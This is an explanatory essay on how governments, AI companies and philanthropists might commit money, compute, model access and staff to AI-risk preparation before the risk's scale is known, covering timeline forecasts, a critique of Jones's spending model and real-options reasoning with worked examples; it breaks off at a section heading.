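# Committing money, compute, access and people before the scale of an AI risk is known

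## The decision: what can be committed, by whom, and what can go wrong

Preparing for AI risk means setting aside money, computing power, staff and permissions now because future AI systems might cause harm. The possible harms range from cyberattacks and engineered pathogens to sudden mass unemployment and, at the extreme, a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Governments, AI companies and philanthropic donors all prepare to some degree. Much of what they would want in an emergency takes months or years to obtain, so they have to start before they know how large the danger is, when it will come or what form it will take.

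Most forecasters think AI will probably cause serious harm by 2050. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave a 70 percent chance. Opinions differ far more about the worst outcomes. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about a quarter of them put the chance at 25 percent or more, and almost half put it below 10 percent.

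### The basic terms

A *commitment* is a use or promise of resources that nobody can undo without loss. An agency that signs a ten-year lease on a data centre has made a commitment, because it owes the rent even if it moves out. A *reserve* is money, compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models), access or people held back for a later need. For example, a company keeps a reserve if it leaves some chips idle so it can test a worrying model at short notice.

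An *option* is a right, paid for in advance, to obtain something later on agreed terms, with no obligation to do so. For instance, if a protective capacity costs 10 now and 25 late, a buyer might pay 2 now for the right to buy it for 12 later. *Lead time* is the time between deciding to obtain a capacity and being able to use it. If a ministry decides in January to build a team to test whether models can help people make biological weapons, and the team runs its first test in March of the next year, the lead time is fourteen months.

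Decision-makers face *deep uncertainty* when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the possible outcomes or even what those outcomes are. A minister with one adviser who expects human-level AI in 2027 and another who expects it in 2050 has no past cases to show which to believe, whereas an insurer can price house fires from records of earlier fires. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how the system works and how to value the results, and people who argue about AI disagree on both.

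### Four resources, and what happens to them in storage

Money is the easiest of the four to hold. It can grow if invested, and for some purposes it buys more each year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, reports that running GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, cost $20 per million tokens (short chunks of text) in late 2022, and that less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. But money cannot shorten lead times by much. A donor with a billion dollars on the first day of a crisis still has to find chips that nobody else has booked and people who know the work.

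Chips held in reserve lose resale value because each new generation does the same calculation for less money and electricity. The reserve's *carrying cost* is this loss plus what the owner pays for space, upkeep and power. A fixed stock of chips also becomes a smaller share of the world's total. The Forethought paper puts growth in the world's computing power for running AI models at roughly 2.5 times a year. If that continues, a stock that makes up 1 percent of the total today would make up 0.4 percent in a year and about 0.06 percent in three. Chips meant to keep pace with rivals who run the newest models would therefore fall behind quickly, but chips meant to run one particular monitoring program would become more useful over time as software improves.

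Access means having permission and the practical means to examine a model that somebody else owns, by querying it before release, reading internal records or questioning the people who train it. Access can't be stored for later use, because the owner can withdraw it. In the autumn of 2026, four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They concluded that AI development there was moving, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published report, saying it was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Anthropic has also said that it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but that arrangement also depends on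 company policy.

People take the longest to obtain and are the hardest to keep. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that research programmes take years to mature and that starting and stopping them whenever forecasts change is expensive. Once trained, people get other job offers, often from the companies they were trained to check. During METR's project, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must step aside, which protects the report but does nothing to keep the researcher.

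### Who commits, and what holds them to it

Governments have more power than anyone else to bind other people, but little power to bind their successors. They can tax, buy, and require companies by law to open their models to inspectors. But a legislature can repeal what an earlier one enacted, and US federal officials generally may not promise money that Congress has not yet appropriated. A signed contract is firmer than a budget plan, because a new government usually has to pay something to cancel it. Compulsory access is still at an early stage. Mother Jones describes requirements for independent audits as slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and argument in Congress.

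AI companies, unlike the others, have the models, most of the chips and many of the experts. A company's managers can set aside computing time almost immediately. They cannot easily bind the company by announcing a safety policy, because they can also revise it, and they do so under pressure from competitors. Sarma and colleagues see the same pressure affecting efforts to measure how far AI systems already automate AI research, which planners badly want to know. A single company may hesitate to collect or share such figures when its rivals do not, both for commercial reasons and for fear of how regulators would interpret them. A company's promise is much stronger when an outsider can enforce it through a contract or a statute.

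Philanthropists do not answer to voters or shareholders, so they can hold money through years when nothing seems to happen. US tax law limits this for private foundations, which must pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets each year. Philanthropists can sign multi-year grants, or endow a separate body with a fixed purpose and give up control of the funds. They cannot compel access to a model, and they cannot outbid AI companies for staff for long. Their money is useful where independence matters. METR, for example, takes no funds from AI companies, so someone else has to pay its researchers.

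### Too early, or too late

An early commitment can go to the wrong thing. In 2020 researchers introduced MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects on which the best model then scored about 43 percent. An agency that built its whole evaluation programme around that test would have looked prudent. But by 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, close to human experts, and soon the leading models' scores were so similar that the test was hardly any use for comparing them. Big physical projects fail in the same way. The planners of the Channel Tunnel mostly left low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferries out of their traffic forecasts, and twenty years after it opened in 1994 the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than they had predicted. Better forecasts were no use by then because the tunnel was already built.

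The other error is to commit too late, which could be unusually harmful with AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates why with a thought experiment in which the last hundred years of technology arrived in ten, while people kept thinking and holding meetings at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to settle his reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course. The paper argues that AI could similarly speed up research without speeding up human decision-making. If so, some preparations, such as agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions, will work only if people begin them beforehand. AI advisers might help later, but the officials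 they advise would still be human and work to parliamentary calendars.

Many people conclude that planners should lean towards acting early because preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too soon. If AI systems become dangerous in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the losses will be severe and easy to trace to the neglect. If nothing much happens until 2050, the world will only have trained some evaluators before it needed them. Sarma and colleagues set out this argument and then a good objection to it. The harms of acting too early are real but diffuse. Rules written too soon can favour large incumbents over start-ups and hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the research that never took place. Worse, anyone can defend any expense by pointing to a catastrophe it might help prevent. Sarma and colleagues therefore look for measures that would be useful on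 every timetable, such as technical expertise in government and the means to test models. This is sensible but doesn't remove the choice, since these measures still compete for the same few experts, and they concede that many of the measures would not mature in time under the shortest credible timelines.

A better forecast would not be enough to decide what to commit and when. Even if everybody agreed that the danger would arrive in 2035, planners would still need to know how long each capacity takes to put in place. One that takes three years could wait until 2032, while one that takes ten would already be late. The probability of a harm also doesn't show whether a given measure would reduce it, and Sarma and colleagues think this gap has led decision-makers to underuse forecasts in the past. Two people who accept the same forecast can still choose differently, because one is an official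 who will be held responsible for a disaster and the other an investor who will be held responsible for a missed opportunity.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Nobody has an agreed date to work from. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts some of the earliest dates. On 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

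The slow end of the range comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80 percent likely that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

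Wording explains part of the gap between published dates. In the AI Impacts survey, the researchers' 50 percent date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for automating every occupation. Portfolio reports that the survey team cannot fully explain the difference. Wording does not explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel. "All white-collar work" and "every mainly non-physical occupation" are nearly the same target, yet the AI Futures Project gives it something like even odds before 2028, while the panel's median falls more than twenty years later. Even the slower view implies considerable risk. An 80 percent chance of AGI this century, with a quarter of that falling by 2039, comes to roughly 20 percent within thirteen years. This figure is approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

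The fast forecasts also change a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had shifted his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for a related milestone, the full automation of coding, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. By November the group was back at 2027 for the AI researcher. The METR report was the largest reason for this last change. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of the acceleration they now infer from that report. Several of these revisions would have occurred during a training programme's three-year lead time.

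Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate, though the evidence is mostly about test scores and revenue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 97 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030; it reached 94 percent in September 2026. Most forecasters, however, correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that AI completes far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark charts imply, and that the gap is widening.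 OpenAI's own study, on a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in the rate of progress. The record is therefore a reason to distrust slow forecasts of test scores, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI will do whole jobs unaided, which is mostly what a planner needs to know.

The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and draws the practical conclusion: a plan that needs more time than that is a bad plan, and so is one that has no fallback if the event comes later. A planner who wants to meet both conditions has to settle several things, more or less in this order:

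1. what the protection would be worth if the harm came;
2. whether to commit now, wait, or buy an option, given the lead time;
3. how to choose if nobody can agree on the odds;
4. whether to buy broad capacity, which helps somewhat against many risks, or targeted capacity, which helps a great deal against one;
5. which contract to use for protection that does not exist yet;
6. how much compute, money, access and trained staff to hold in reserve;
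7. which trigger (a condition agreed in advance) opens the reserve, and what makes the promise hold.

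## Estimating what protection is worth

To estimate what protection against a risk to life is worth, economists usually start from what people will pay to make their own death slightly less likely. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. US agencies use a figure of about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

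The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). That could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year for two decades. But $100,000 is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and if the money removed only a third of it, they should pay at most a third as much.

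Jones compares this with Covid-19, when people in the United States stayed at home and businesses closed, at a cost of nearly 4 percent of GDP, to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones doesn't give the comparison much weight, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount to give up.

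### How the model works

The short calculation leaves out how much the spending reduces the risk, so Jones builds a model that includes it. In the model, one person represents the whole population and for ten years divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. At the end of the ten years, either AI kills everyone or the danger has passed. The best amount to spend is reached when one more dollar of protection is worth as much as one more dollar of consumption.

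Jones assumes that spending x lowers the risk of extinction along this curve:

risk(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. The curve is steepest at the start, so the first dollars remove the most risk. Jones gives each input a baseline value and a range, which he later uses to test the result.

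| Input | Baseline | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger has passed | 10 | 5–20 |

The baseline gives no weight to people not yet born. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, similarly argues, without appealing to the distant future, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks.

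In Jones's model the best spending is zero when

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the third input in the table. Willingness to pay is the value of the removable risk, measured in years of income. A typical 40-year-old has about 40 years left to live but will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, this is about 120 times a year's consumption. The removable risk is 0.5 percent, so willingness to pay is 0.5 percent of 120, or 0.6. The left side is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above one, and the best level of spending works out to 15.8 percent of GDP a year. If the spending is only a fifth as effective, or the removable share is a fifth as large, the left side falls to 0.6 and the best level of spending is zero.

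Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing each input at random from its range with every value equally likely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8 percent. These shares of runs are not the odds that spending is worthwhile, because they depend on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has evidence that an effectiveness of 10 percent is exactly as likely as one of 90 percent.

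### A problem with the costs

The baseline result fails a simple check because the spending would cost more than the protection is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and, in Jones's results, lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, and removing the entire risk would be worth $100,000.

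The cause seems to be that Jones counts the benefit of ten years of spending, which is why the number of years appears in his condition, but the cost of only one. If both cover ten years, the years cancel out and the best spending is zero when effectiveness × willingness to pay is below one. The baseline inputs then give 0.3 instead of 3, so the best spending is zero. Jones's August 2025 slides are consistent with this. In them, spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, which means paying about $85,000 per person for a benefit worth $25,000. With the correction, the best spending would probably also be zero in most of the 10 million runs.

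*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a theorem from information security that gives a further check. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37 percent of the expected loss. The same limit holds for a curve of the shape Jones uses, if the loss includes only what spending could prevent. In his baseline that loss is $50,000 per person, so the limit is about $18,500, or roughly 2 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Spending even this much would be worthwhile only if it were far more effective than he assumes.

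The economist Judith Chevalier does not mention the mismatch in her published comment on the paper, and Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, repeated the 8 percent average. The corrected model can still support large spending if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the corrected condition gives 1.5, and some spending is worthwhile again.

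### How much the money would achieve

Correcting the costs still leaves the effectiveness of the spending uncertain, because Jones assumed it rather than measuring it. His July 2025 slides list the evidence on this as an open question. He may also have become more cautious about his conclusion. In the abstract of his January 2025 draft, he called spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year "optimal" in most of the scenarios. By March, he wrote that such spending "can be justified".

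The input is strange to estimate because it describes the effect of spending a full year of US output, about $30 trillion, on AI safety, and nobody has experience of spending that much on it. It also gives very little information about the effect of the first $10 billion, which might pay for a few cheap and very effective measures that a smooth curve misses.

A more practical method is to calculate how much a given sum would have to reduce the risk to be worth spending. Valued at $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Jones calls $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify", and one year of that spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about one in 34,000. The same method works for smaller purchases, such as a protective capacity that costs $10 billion now or $25 billion if bought late. Buying it now is worthwhile if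 it lowers the risk by at least 3 in a million, but at the late price it would have to lower the risk by more than 7 in a million.

Some critics doubt that the money would lower the risk at all. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (factors of ten), an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper, points out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. The commenter fears that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than spending nothing. This possibility is missing from Jones's curve, on which more spending never raises the risk. The omission matters most for work that also makes AI more capable, where even the people doing it may disagree about whether the net effect is good.

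Another commenter objects that some charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the value Jones uses for a life. This objection is serious for a donor who can give to anyone, but weaker for a government deciding how to protect its own citizens, because it would also count against most of what the government already spends on road and air safety.

Other models have the same gap. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, even at the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. That figure comes from comparing a risky AI with one that is certain to turn out well, so it is the value of complete safety, which nobody can currently provide.

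*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) measures what is given up for safety in services lost to an AI company's customers instead of in GDP. The company starts by using 50 percent of its computing power to make its models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 percent to 14 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received during an 18-month period of very fast progress. This would be an excellent trade, but it depends on assumptions about how well safety research works, and Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario rather than an estimate of real probabilities.

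The size of the danger is also disputed. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises Jones and similar work for assuming that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. If some such systems would have reasons to leave people alone, the chance of losing control of AI is higher than the chance of extinction, and Jones's calculation should use only the chance of extinction.

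### Who would pay

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly but doubts that the value of a statistical life shows how much people will pay to prevent extinction. Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier tests this assumption against spending on asteroid defence, since asteroids also threaten the whole planet. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion, on a generous count, to lower the risk of losing its population to an asteroid by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model.

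The estimate is rough, since it includes her guess that the programme permanently halved the risk. Low spending also doesn't prove that people care little about extinction. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60 percent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. People may be bad at judging whether a budget is large enough for a very unlikely disaster, and with AI they cannot look up the probability.

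Chevalier's other explanation is that countries leave the prevention of extinction to each other. A nation that prevents an extinction pays the full cost, but most of the people it saves live elsewhere. Covid measures were different, because people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. With AI, other countries might also undo some of the protection. If the United States accepted costly limits on AI development, a poorer country might speed up its own development to gain the economic benefits.

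### What people spend now

Nobody publishes a full total for spending on AI safety. The best available figures cover outside funders, mostly philanthropists. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grant-making platform last updated on 1 November, lists the main funders. The amounts it gives add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expects to give $1 billion in 2026, more than half of that year's total. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some grants appear twice. The totals also leave out what governments and AI companies spend themselves.

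Jones told Stanford's business school that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and put it at at least 1 percent of US GDP, or over $310 billion a year. The expected $1.8 billion is about 0.006 percent of US GDP. Even if governments and companies together spent ten times as much as the outside funders, the total would be below 0.1 percent.

The case for spending somewhat more than this is much stronger than the case for spending 1 percent of GDP. At $10 million per American life, $1.8 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of extinction by about one in two million. Even someone quite pessimistic about safety research could believe it would. Spending 1 percent of GDP, or $310 billion, would have to lower the risk by about one in 11,000 every year.

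It is also hard to see who would receive $310 billion. Economists use the term *absorptive capacity* for the amount of money a field can use in a given period before more money achieves little. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to the technology news site TNW. The proposed budget would put more than forty times that amount, in a single year, into a field that already competes with AI companies for a small number of experts. Much of the money would probably go to higher salaries and weaker projects.

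The limit is less severe if the "spending" means giving something up. Most of the 4 percent of GDP in Jones's Covid comparison was output that people never produced, so nobody had to find projects to spend it on. Slowing AI development, which Jones lists among the possible strategies, would similarly mean giving up output. It would need far fewer new researchers than a $310 billion grant programme, but it would face Chevalier's problem of other countries speeding up.

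## Commit now, wait, or buy an option

Even when a protective measure is worth its price, it can be better to wait before buying it. Suppose an agency can spend 10 on a laboratory for testing one particular design of AI model. There is an even chance that companies will still use that design next year, in which case the laboratory will prevent a loss of 30. Otherwise it will prevent nothing. The expected benefit is 15, so building now gains 5 on average. If the agency could instead wait a year, see which design the companies use, and still finish the laboratory in time, it would gain 20 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 10. Waiting is worth twice as much because the agency spends the 10 only if the laboratory is needed.

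The difference of 5 is the *option value of waiting*, what people gain by keeping a decision open until they know more. Economists call the study of such decisions real options theory, because the chance to build later resembles a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price.

### Why a positive expected value is not enough

The theory began with work on the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed a complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as if it were certain. They considered a tract of land that a government can preserve or develop in each of two periods. The government can develop preserved land later but cannot restore developed land, and by the second period it will know more about what each use is worth.

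Analysts usually replaced the uncertain future benefits with their averages and chose the use with the larger total. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having done this too. The method leaves out

option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

"Preserve" and "develop" stand for the second-period benefits of each use, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the result of choosing now based on the averages. The first is never smaller than the second, because a government that learns nothing useful can still make the choice it would have made without the information. For the laboratory, the two terms are 10 and 5.

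Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by studying a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. People seem to follow the same logic in practice. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversebility effect*, subjects who expected more information before their next choice took positions that were easier to reverse.

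Dixit and Pindyck applied this reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In a simple case, a firm can build a factory now or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Fisher showed that the firm's gain from waiting has the same formula as the government's gain from leaving land undeveloped.

How far benefits should exceed costs before anyone commits depends on how quickly the benefits change. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, whose opening example is a canal through the Everglades, assumed that a project's value drifts up and down at random and that the investor can wait for ever. The investor should then commit only when

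benefit ÷ cost ≥ ε ÷ (ε − 1)

where ε is the positive solution of ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = r. In this equation σ² is the variance of the yearly percentage change in the benefit, α is its expected growth rate and r is the interest rate. If the benefit has no trend and both σ² and r are 0.02, ε is 2, so the benefit should be twice the cost. A variance of 0.02 means typical yearly swings of about 14 percent, which is calmer than the stock market.

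This "twice the cost" result may be a poor guide to buying protection against AI because it assumes that the opportunity lasts. With the same variance and interest rate, the required ratio of benefit to cost falls from 2.00 to 1.20 if the benefit shrinks by 5 percent a year, and to 1.04 if it shrinks by 25 percent. McDonald and Siegel also consider a project that might suddenly become worthless, and show that the investor should add the yearly chance of this to the interest rate. By their formula, a 20 percent yearly chance lowers the required ratio from 2.00 to about 1.24. This case is much closer to AI protection, since a defence is worth little after the disaster it was meant to prevent.

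### Irreversible harm pulls the other way

Acting is irreversible in the canal and factory cases, but failing to act can be irreversible too. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that environmental policy involves both. A power company cannot recover what it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so cutting them now brings what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit", which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects, so it can be biased in either direction.

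AI policy has the same two-sided problem. A government that builds a monitoring centre for a danger that never appears has wasted the money. But if a company publishes a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies. Not knowing enough yet is therefore a reason to postpone both the monitoring centre and the release. Pindyck adds that both effects grow with the amount of uncertainty and the speed at which people will resolve it.

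In environmental policy, irreversible costs are often a stronger reason to wait than irreversible damage is to act early, according to Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee. Sims re-examined this result for damage that begins at a tipping point. There is little reason to expect the same ranking for every AI risk, because it depends on how much the protection costs and how much of it would be lost by buying late.

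### The capacity example

The following example combines these effects. A protective capacity would prevent a loss of 100 if an AI risk proves severe, and would do nothing otherwise. It costs 10 if the planner buys it now. If the planner waits until the risk has proved severe, it costs 25 and prevents only 40 of the loss, because some of the harm has already happened. The planner can also pay 2 now for an option, then learn whether the risk is severe before deciding whether to pay 12 more to use it. Using the option prevents the full loss of 100. Assume for now that the warning about severity is accurate and the supplier delivers.

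If p is the probability that the risk is severe, the average gains over doing nothing are:

- commit now: 100p − 10
- wait: p × (40 − 25) = 15p
- buy the option: p × (100 − 12) − 2 = 88p − 2

| Chance that the risk is severe | Commit now | Wait | Buy the option | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −9.0 | 0.2 | −1.1 | Wait |
| 5% | −5.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | Option |
| 20% | 10.0 | 3.0 | 15.6 | Option |
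| 50% | 40.0 | 7.5 | 42.0 | Option |
| 80% | 70.0 | 12.0 | 68.4 | Commit |

At 20 percent, buying the option is the best choice, with an expected gain of 15.6, compared with 10 for committing now and 3 for waiting.

Waiting and buying the option are equally good when 15p = 88p − 2, which gives p = 2/73, or about 2.7 percent. Buying the option and committing are equally good when 88p − 2 = 100p − 10, which gives p = 8/12, or about 67 percent. The planner should therefore wait if p is below 2.7 percent, buy the option if it is between 2.7 and 67 percent, and commit if it is above 67 percent.

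The upper limit is high because someone who buys the option and never needs it pays only 2, which is 8 less than committing at the start. Someone who buys the option and uses it pays 14 in total, 4 more than committing at the start. Committing is therefore better only if the risk is at least twice as likely to be severe as not.

People who disagree about AI can therefore still agree on what to buy. One planner who puts the chance of severe harm at 5 percent and another who puts it at 60 percent should both choose the option. (If they cannot agree even on a range, they can compare the choices by *regret*, the gap between what a choice yields in some case and what the best choice would have yielded.)

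Often the planner can't buy an option and must choose between committing now and waiting. The two are equally good at a probability of 10/85, or about 11.8 percent. Committing has a positive expected value above 10 percent, so being able to wait changes the decision only between 10 and 11.8 percent. The range is this narrow because a late purchase prevents much less of the loss. If it still cost 25 but prevented the full 100, the planner should wait at any probability up to 40 percent.

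The same formulas show how much to pay for an option. At a probability of 20 percent, and if using the option costs another 12, the planner should prefer it to committing now at any price up to 7.6. A price of 5 would therefore still be a good deal, even though it is more than twice the price in the example.

### What information must do

Waiting helps only if the planner learns something in the meantime. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, therefore lists three conditions for waiting to have value: uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to gather new information. Fisher adds that the information is useless to someone who can no longer change course.

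In the capacity example, the information has to arrive before the option's holder must decide whether to use it. If the holder has to decide without it, using the option would cost 14 for capacity that was on sale for 10, so buying the option would be worse than committing at the start. All of the option's advantage over an early purchase comes from learning in time that the risk is not severe.

The information must also be able to change the choice. Suppose a planner who puts the risk at 20 percent can fund a study that will move the estimate to either 10 or 30 percent. The option is the best choice at all three estimates, so the study is worth nothing for this decision. To be worth paying for, it would need some chance of moving the estimate below 2.7 percent or above 67 percent. Even a perfect forecast today would be worth only 2.4. The planner would buy the capacity for 10 only if the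 risk were severe, for an average gain of 18, which is 2.4 more than the option already provides. Without an option for sale, the forecast would be worth 8.

Some things can't be learned just by waiting. Arrow and Fisher assumed that people learn about the consequences of developing land whether or not anyone develops it, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". Learning about AI capabilities is partly independent in this sense, because companies will release new models whatever a ministry does. But the ministry will not find out whether its own inspectors can detect a hidden danger in a model until it hires some and lets them try.

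### The latest safe date

Waiting also has a deadline. For any capacity,

latest safe date = date of need − lead time − time to approve the purchase − margin for delays

Suppose a health ministry wants a biological testing team working by January 2030. Building the team takes fourteen months, approval takes four, and the ministry allows three for delays, so it must start by April 2028. Evidence that arrives in the summer of 2028 will be too late to inform the decision to start, however good it is.

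Nobody knows when preparations for an AI risk will be needed, so planners have to decide how large a chance of being late they can accept. If preparations must be ready when AGI arrives and planners accept a 20 percent chance of being late, the deadline is about 2039, based on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Allowing a year for approval and delays, planners should commit by 2035 to preparations that take three years and by 2028 to those that take ten. On the AI Futures Project's much earlier dates, anything that takes more than about a year is probably already late.

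Planners who find both forecasts credible can split the purchase, since its parts have different lead times. Suppose a secure data centre needs three years for its site and electricity connection and nine months for its chips. The planners can commit to the site and connection now and buy the chips later, because chips lose value quickly in storage. An option has much the same effect, because the supplier does the slow work in advance. If the supplier has completed two years of a three-year project when the buyer signs, the buyer can safely wait two years longer to use the option than to start a project from nothing.

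The danger may also arrive before the evidence. In the capacity example, suppose a study will settle whether the risk is severe, and the capacity will still cost 10 if the answer comes in time. If the risk is severe and the answer comes too late, the planner must buy late, paying 25 to prevent 40. At a 20 percent chance of severity, waiting for the study gains

18 − 15s

where s is the chance that a severe risk arrives before the answer. The option gains 15.6, provided the holder can still use it when the danger appears, so waiting for the study is better only if s is below 16 percent. Without an option for sale, waiting is better than committing as long as s is below about 53 percent. An unreliable research timetable is therefore a strong reason to buy an option, but a much weaker reason to commit fully.

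Long lead times do not always favour an early start. Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, studied projects that firms build over time and can adjust as news comes in. When the value of the finished project was moderately uncertain, a firm that looked only at expected value could invest far too much. But a country whose defences are late may lose much more than the profits a firm loses by finishing late. This favours starting early on projects that planners can stop, and spending as little as possible before the evidence arrives.

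### Pilots as paid learning

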